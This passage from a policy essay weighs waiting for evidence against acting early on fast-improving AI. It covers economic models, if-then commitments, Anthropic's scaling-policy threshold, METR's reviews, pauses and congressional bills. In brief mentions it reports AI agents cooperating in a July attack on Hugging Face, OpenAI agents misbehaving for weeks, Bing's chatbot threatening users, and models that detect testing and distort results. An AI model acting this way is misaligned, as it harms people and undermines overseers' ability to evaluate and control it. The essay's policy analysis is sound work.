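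Other simplifications favour waiting. The model leaves out false alarms, which people who wait for warnings will sometimes act on. If they do so in 20 per cent of the cases where there is no danger, the threshold for q rises to about 85 per cent. Late action may also cost more than early action, since more people will depend on AI by then and rushed remedies are usually expensive. If it costs five times as much, the threshold is about 84 per cent. If it costs twenty times as much, waiting is never the better choice, even if a warning is guaranteed.

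If a precaution costs 1 instead of 10, it is worth taking now unless q is above 98 per cent. Few people on either side of the dispute would claim to be that confident of a timely warning, so the serious disagreement should be about expensive measures.

Sceptics have a simpler reply: 5 per cent is far too high a value for p. If p is below 1 per cent, waiting is better in this model even if no warning ever comes, because the expected loss from waiting is smaller than the loss from taking the precaution. At 2 per cent, waiting is better if q is just over one half. At 10 per cent, q has to exceed 91 per cent. Much of the disagreement about whether to wait is between people who differ only about p.

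Other sceptics refuse to estimate a probability. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI, because there are no past cases to calibrate an estimate against. This objection has force, since anyone who sets the loss at a billion instead of a thousand can justify the same precaution with a probability of one in 100 million, and could do so for almost any imagined disaster.

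A government that refuses to give a number for p still acts on an implicit estimate. If it turns down the precaution when q is 50 per cent, it is behaving as if p were below 2 per cent. It would need a reason to be that confident, and a lack of past cases is not one. The lack of past cases does support spending on evidence that would narrow the range for p, and it counts against any policy that makes sense only at one value of p.

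### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the small model, information arrives by itself. In reality, people may learn about a technology through time and study or by using it. Economists who make different assumptions about this reach nearly opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage in each will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. People learn about this risk only as time passes, and the longer they go without a disaster, the less likely one seems.

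In their numerical example, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under their rule for updating beliefs, 20 years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8 per cent, and 40 years would lower it to about 3 per cent. They assume that half of the sectors using the new technology cannot go back to the old one, and that damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once people are fairly sure that nothing is wrong. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

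Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, for two reasons. First, the technology's damage grows along with its abilities, so each year of fast improvement increases the harm of being stuck with it. Second, fast growth puts so much of the benefit in the distant future that a few years' delay hardly reduces the total, whereas a disaster could ruin it. The result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the technology would still produce more than it destroyed, they find that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

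They also find that companies left to themselves switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk looks low enough, and let companies in other sectors choose freely.

This is a useful argument against the common assumption that a more promising technology should be restricted less, but it does not describe a takeoff. The new technology in the example grows at 2.6 or 3.8 per cent a year, and the model works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, set at 4 per cent. Even in Christiano's gradual takeoff, world output grows by about 19 per cent a year. The model's restrictions also apply only to where people use AI and do not slow its improvement. Years without a disaster are reassuring in the model because the disaster, if one is coming, is equally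 likely to strike in any year. If danger instead appears only once AI can defeat correction, such years before that point are much weaker evidence of safety.

Gans changes the assumption about learning. In his model, nobody can discover the harm without using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. There are two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each if fully adopted, and also does damage d, larger than b, if it turns out to be harmful. The probability of harm is μ, and δ is the weight people give to the second period. If people can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

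b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are what people expect to gain or lose in the first period. The last term is the second period's benefit, which they get only if AI proves harmless, because otherwise they stop using it.

When b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, people should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent if they can't learn from adopting it. If they can learn, they should adopt it up to about 39 per cent. At 35 per cent, they expect to lose 0.4 in the first period, but what they learn is worth 0.585 in the second, so their worry about AI leads them to adopt it early to find out whether it is harmful.

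The conclusion weakens if adoption is permanent. Optimists should then hold back a little, while mild pessimists should still try AI on a limited scale to learn. With the same numbers and a 27 per cent chance of harm, the best choice is to adopt AI for a little under half of its possible uses. If laboratories can discover the harm without any adoption, which is closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the reason to hurry disappears.

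Gans writes mainly about harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. He is probably right that some facts about these harms can be learned only once AI is in use. No laboratory test could have shown how pupils would behave after two years with a chatbot. He is much less persuasive about catastrophes, where the first evidence of danger may be the harm itself. People learned a good deal from the July attack about how AI agents cooperate, and nearly all the agents in it ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Learning this did not require wider adoption, which would have added risk.

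In another paper, Gans finds that legal liability after the fact does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This result, too, depends on the company, its insurers and the courts surviving the harm.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a third model, which includes both ways of learning. Knowledge comes from scaling a technology up and from letting time pass at a given scale, since some side effects take years to show. In the model, scaling is irreversible, and the company doing it may know more than its regulator. The company is also more willing to gamble than society is, either because it would keep an outsized share of the gains or because others would bear much of the loss.

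They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale in each period that changes as evidence comes in. They prove that this rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. Roughly, a company that likes risk more than society does will go slower than the cap only when it has a good reason, and society benefits from that caution too. They also prove that it is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. The proofs do not settle how high the cap should be, who should set it, or how to enforce it.

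Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "seems premature" in hindsight. They write that stronger systems had done no significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Hindsight is also a poor way to judge a precaution. If the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a precaution will turn out to have been unnecessary 19 times out of 20, even when taking it was the right decision.

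### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make this choice for everyone, usually knowing less than the companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report deliberately recommends no policy.

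Developers have sometimes acted before they had proof of danger. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models that year with extra safeguards against helping people make weapons. None of the companies could confirm or rule out that its model was dangerous. The safeguards were fairly cheap because the companies could still sell the models, so withholding the models would have been a harder test of their willingness to act without proof.

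Casper and colleagues argue that demands for a high standard of evidence have a bad history. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. In both disputes, companies whose interests were threatened had promoted doubt and called for more research, which delayed regulation for years.

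They add that the available evidence about AI is skewed even when nobody acts in bad faith. Companies choose what to publish, and Microsoft never publicly reported why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers study what they can measure. A long run of success also looks like proof of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of that record.

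The tobacco and fossil fuel cases are good evidence that people can abuse a demand for proof, but weaker evidence that governments should act on AI now. By 1965 smoking had already killed many people, and researchers could count them. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there are no victims to count. Casper and colleagues also picked disputes in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair sample would include false alarms, but few people write histories of those. The cases do show how much harm delay can do when a danger is real. In both, society survived and could sue the companies afterwards, which might not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

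Governor Newsom called for empirical analysis when he vetoed SB 1047, and he appointed a group of scholars to provide it. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling, simulation, deliberate attacks on systems and comparison with past technologies as evidence, as well as observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. That is true, but the prediction rests on thoroughly tested physics, and there is no comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.

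The report also warns that chances to act do not last. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student's program, meant to count the machines on the network, got out of his control and disabled or slowed between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. By the time the internet had become commercial, its weak security was too deeply built in to replace cheaply.

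### Rules that produce evidence

People would disagree much less about waiting for evidence if they said which rules they meant. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments use these rules to get the evidence they lack.

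They list 15 such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, even ones they didn't plan to release, let independent experts assess the risks, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. The law would protect employees who reported violations. No one would have to agree beforehand on which danger is real. In the small model, rules of this kind help both by having a low c and by raising q.

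Supporters of evidence-based policy say much the same. In an earlier article, many of them argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised the article's proposals as too vague to act on, and objected that five of its seventeen authors had ties to industry that it did not list. The later version, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), says that policy should help to generate evidence as well as rely on it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to speed up that work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks governments to set up reporting by the leading developers.

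Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* asks policymakers to help scientists reach consensus, including on what remains unknown. A standing body that did this work in advance could speed up the response to a warning.

Opponents worry that reporting rules are a first step towards stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happened, it would be because the reports had persuaded people. A better objection is that information helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff had seen their agents misbehave for weeks before the July attack. Under a reporting rule, a regulator would have known too, but would still have needed the power to stop the tests and the willingness to use it.

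People still disagree about whether a government may impose a burdensome restriction before anyone has proved the danger. Process rules make that question easier to answer but do not remove it, and rapid capability gains may force governments to answer it before anyone has learned much from the reports.

### Resilience, and the price of acting early

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, than impose restrictions based on speculative forecasts. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. Better-defended software and faster recovery from attacks are useful whether an attack comes from an AI, a criminal using one, or a criminal working alone, so governments can invest in them without first estimating p.

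In the small model, resilience lowers L, the loss from a catastrophe. If it halves L to 500, the threshold for q falls from 81 to 61 per cent. If it brings L below 200, waiting is always better. Gans finds a similar effect in his model, where people who can limit the damage have less need to find out about it early. So for harms that society can absorb, resilience is an alternative to precaution, and it avoids most of the damage that a mistaken restriction would do.

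Resilience also takes time to build. If Anthropic had released Mythos to the public sooner, its partners would have had more unfixed flaws at the time. Resilience also offers little protection against an AI that could stop people from recovering. It therefore depends on some of the same conditions as waiting, in particular that early failures are survivable and that there is enough time between them.

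Premature rules can also do lasting damage by making better ones harder to adopt. The California report gives a good example, though it uses it for another purpose. The first US law on cigarette labels, in 1966, required one mild sentence saying that smoking might be hazardous, which tobacco companies had lobbied for. South Dakota had considered requiring a skull and crossbones, but the weaker federal approach pre-empted stronger efforts by the states.

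AI rules can go out of date faster than rules for cigarette labels. SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost. Within months of its veto, much of the progress in AI was coming from models that used more computing power while answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that building a model with a given level of performance took less computing power. A law tied to the old measure would have missed some of the models it was meant to cover unless someone updated it. Heavy paperwork also tends to favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and may then defend a bad rule because it keeps out competitors.

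These drawbacks are a reason to make early rules easy to change. A restriction that lapses after two years unless lawmakers renew it is closer to the reversible choice in Arrow and Fisher's argument, because the government can let it expire. But an expiry date gives companies a reason to wait for the rule to end instead of adapting to it, and if AI is improving quickly, there may be less than two years to find out whether the rule was right.

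## Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action

A company or government that waits for evidence can respond sooner if it decides beforehand which evidence would make it act and what it would then do. Researchers call this an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky (2024) set out the idea in an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. In a second article, Karnofsky (2024) gave the general form: if an AI model has capability X, which serves as a tripwire, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment if necessary.

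People who disagree about how close the danger is can make the same promise, because they only have to agree on what they would do if it came. Someone who thinks no model will ever reach the tripwire expects to give up little by promising. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar. All of these commitments were voluntary.

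If-then commitments save time because people agree on what a test result would mean, and how to respond, before they see it. METR took about five months to revise its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, and a debate about what a result means could easily take longer if it starts only after the result arrives. People who have already agreed only have to run the test and carry out the plan.

### What fast gains do to a commitment

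A workable commitment needs a threshold for action, a test that detects when it has been crossed, a safety margin below it, a response prepared in advance, and someone obliged to carry out that response. Fast capability gains make all of these harder to achieve.

A threshold should be precise enough that two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model has crossed it. "Helps people make biological weapons" is too loose, since a library also helps a little. A list of laboratory steps that a novice could complete with the model's help would be much better. But precise thresholds go out of date as methods change. After an abrupt gain in capabilities, a single new model could also cross several thresholds, and its developer would need all the corresponding measures at once.

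Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR's time horizons are already unreliable above 16 hours. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August 2026, meaning that models did too well on them for the scores to reveal much. A developer whose tests have saturated has to rely on softer evidence, such as the opinions of its staff.

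The safety margin has to cover the growth in ability between the last clean test and the end of the response. If ability grows by doublings, then

trigger level = danger level / (e × 2^((i + r) / d))

Here i is the time between tests, r is the time the response takes, d is the doubling time, and e is the factor by which a test might understate a model's ability. Suppose again that the danger level is a time horizon of 160 hours. Suppose also that developers test every three months and that a test might understate ability by a factor of two. The table compares a 12-month response with one that takes three months because people prepared it in advance.

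| Doubling time | Trigger for a 12-month response | Trigger for a 3-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | 44 hours |
| 4 months | 6 hours | 28 hours |
| 2 months | 27 minutes | 10 hours |

Preparation helps most when ability grows fastest. If ability doubled every two months, people who hadn't prepared would have to act when a model could do only about half an hour's work, and hardly anyone would agree to that. With a plan ready, they could wait until a model could do 10 hours' work, when the evidence of danger would probably be much better. But the margin doesn't allow for sudden jumps. If ability quadrupled overnight just after a clean test, models could reach the danger level in only two months, a month before the next test.

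A prepared measure also has to work. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models, and it raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost sevenfold in eleven months, so a fault that was tolerable when it appeared may no longer be tolerable when someone finds it.

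Finally, a threshold only works if someone acts when it is crossed. OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehave for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and restarted the tests anyway. The faster a company's models are improving, the more it gives up by stopping, so the people with the power to stop will be under the most pressure to continue just when the threshold matters. Requiring them to stop unless they can publicly justify continuing would help a little.

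### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include such a commitment, with a fixed trigger. Above a set level of capability, Anthropic would halt training unless it was sure that the model would be safe. Anthropic replaced this in February 2026 with more flexible responses, Semafor reported, and one executive said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, argued for the change. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

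The new policy kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers found the wording unclear, so in April Anthropic explained what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress. The relevant version is now Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

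In August, Anthropic's public answer was "not yet". The company said in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure that the acceleration was below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would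 have been more informative than "less than two".

The answer changed within three months of the August report. In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's review of the August report, published on 5 November, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in mid-July. The next day, Cotra concluded from METR's measurements that Anthropic had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, the company had said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that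 both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Careful people could have defended either answer for months. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis, so the uncertainty was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2. The policy's wording also leaves people to decide which earlier period to compare with, how long a rate has to last to count as sustained, and how much weight to give to models that don't exist yet.

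Anthropic could have fixed much of this in advance by naming the data, the baseline and how confident it had to be. "We will act once we think there is a one in four chance that progress has doubled" is an easier promise to keep than "we will act when progress doubles", though it sounds vaguer, because uncertainty about the estimate no longer gives the company a reason to wait. Based on the private figures, that promise would probably have triggered action in August.

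Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It chose a threshold that works as an early warning, and METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so declaring the threshold met a few months late probably did little harm. The company counted expected progress, so it declared the threshold met before it thought any one model had reached it. It also gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible, and it would not have faced that criticism if it had published no threshold.

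The larger weakness is that when Anthropic decided its research had sped up enough to cross the threshold, its general plan for dealing with the speed of research was still two months away. In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic planned to write a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

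### Companies that assess themselves

Outside reviewers matter even when a company reaches the right answer. In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion in its May review but thought the report didn't adequately support it. Much of the argument relied on a staff survey with few participants and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

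METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. This is an awkward way to establish safety, because part of the evidence came from letting people use the model and seeing that nothing terrible happened.

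The terms of review have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November reviews, METR had much more access and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

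Anthropic also has an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of the risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that the Trust had not requested one when the August report came out.

Even good reviews arrive late. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would almost have doubled by then. Several people have since proposed embedded auditors, who would work inside a company all year, and one of their main attractions is that they could shorten this delay.

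### Proof of safety, speed limits and pauses

One alternative to a tripwire is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they continue. Developers then lose time when tests are inconclusive, which gives them a reason to invest in better tests. But nobody has a reliable method for proving that an advanced model is safe, or for judging somebody else's proof. If a regulator had required a convincing case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February report would have failed, even though METR thought the report's conclusion was right.

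Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects endless disputes over which ones to block, because no one knows much about assessing the risks. A regulator can count chips without settling those disputes. But as algorithms improve, companies can get more progress from the same chips, so a fixed cap would gradually become less restrictive.

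In a September 2026 GovAI paper on intelligence explosions, Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues call for auditors inside the leading companies. They also want the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. These reports would give governments the information they need to notice an acceleration.

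Chan and his co-authors would also have governments set concrete safety requirements for continuing development and limit how fast capabilities grow. Companies would run AI research in secure, isolated environments, and people would monitor the riskiest experiments and be able to shut them down. They also want governments to develop tools in advance for verifying an international agreement to slow down. Having those tools ready would shorten the response even if nobody agreed on a tripwire.

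Unlike any dangerous-capability test, a speed limit doesn't require people to know which danger is coming, and it gives them more time to find out. But it does require a way to measure speed, and the arguments over Anthropic's factor of two suggest that companies and regulators would fight over that as well.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a version that is easier to check. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a regulator could extend the wait. This is meant to prevent a chain of AI systems from building their successors without people understanding what those systems are doing. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

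Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had decided it needed better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

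The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research on algorithms continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what it discovers in the later training run. The delay therefore gives the rest of the world almost no extra time. But its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work before training starts may be worth far more than a three-day postponement.

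Waiting periods do better because they repeatedly interrupt the feedback loop. In the model, if companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. Even if dangerous levels were another six generations of Claude models away, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

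Häggström and Lifland both want companies to stop. Lifland's reason is that making superintelligence safe would probably take many years, longer than the United States' lead. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but it has no stated test.

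### Rivals, loopholes and false alarms

A company that keeps its promise to stop may only hand its lead to a competitor that made no such promise. If it is three months ahead and pauses for a year, a rival reaches the same level after three months, so the pause gives the world at most three extra months. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by employees of AI companies, says that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down on their own, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

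That is a good argument against relying on unilateral pauses, but a weaker one against commitments that take effect only when others join. In June, Anthropic said that a pause would have to include the leading developers and a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the company was sincere. He may be right, but a verified agreement would bind the company either way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends extending the idea to governments through a conditional treaty, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

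Developers can also game thresholds. A developer that chooses its own tests can pick ones its models will fail, and it can stop testing once it gets the result it wants. It could avoid Amodei's waiting period by releasing many slightly improved models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it would apply to every improvement, however small. Models may also distort the results if they can tell when they are being tested.

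The simplest way for a developer to avoid acting on a threshold is to change it. Companies have to be free to revise bad rules, and some early thresholds may have been set too low. But if a developer revises a threshold as its models approach it, nobody can tell whether the developer has learned that the threshold was wrong or no longer wants to act on it. Requiring a delay or an outsider's agreement before changes take effect would help. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) after some earlier, temporary slowdowns. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of each company deciding as it went along.

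A trigger strict enough to catch most real cases will also cause false alarms. Suppose a company must act when AI has doubled its pace of progress, and its estimates of the speedup have a standard error of 0.3, close to that of METR's estimates. If it acts only on estimates above 2, it will miss a true doubling half the time. To catch 95 per cent of true doublings, it must act on any estimate above 1.5. It would then also act half the time when the true speedup was 1.5, and about one time in six when it was 1.2.

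Whether this is acceptable depends on what "act" means. Extra testing and a call to the regulator cause little enough disruption to be worth doing at 1.5 even if most alarms prove false, but stopping all research is too disruptive for that. A sensible commitment would therefore have several triggers, each tied to a more disruptive measure than the last, so that people could respond to weak evidence without risking the company. Staff who have carried out a small pause and restarted afterwards are also more likely to know how to carry out a large one.

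### Three bills in Congress

Legislation could deal with rivals inside the United States by binding all of them at once. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced AI, and each would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

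Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because an AI that speeds up research does so before the public sees it. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

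It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

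Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time. If they double every two months, they would grow about 500-fold. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. On that forecast, the speed limit could easily take effect after the event it is meant to prevent.

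The draft's one provision for this would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. But the Secretary would have that power long before the government had its own evaluators and standards, and so would have to decide largely on evidence from the companies and any outside reviewers they had let in. There may soon be more outside reviewers, since the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.
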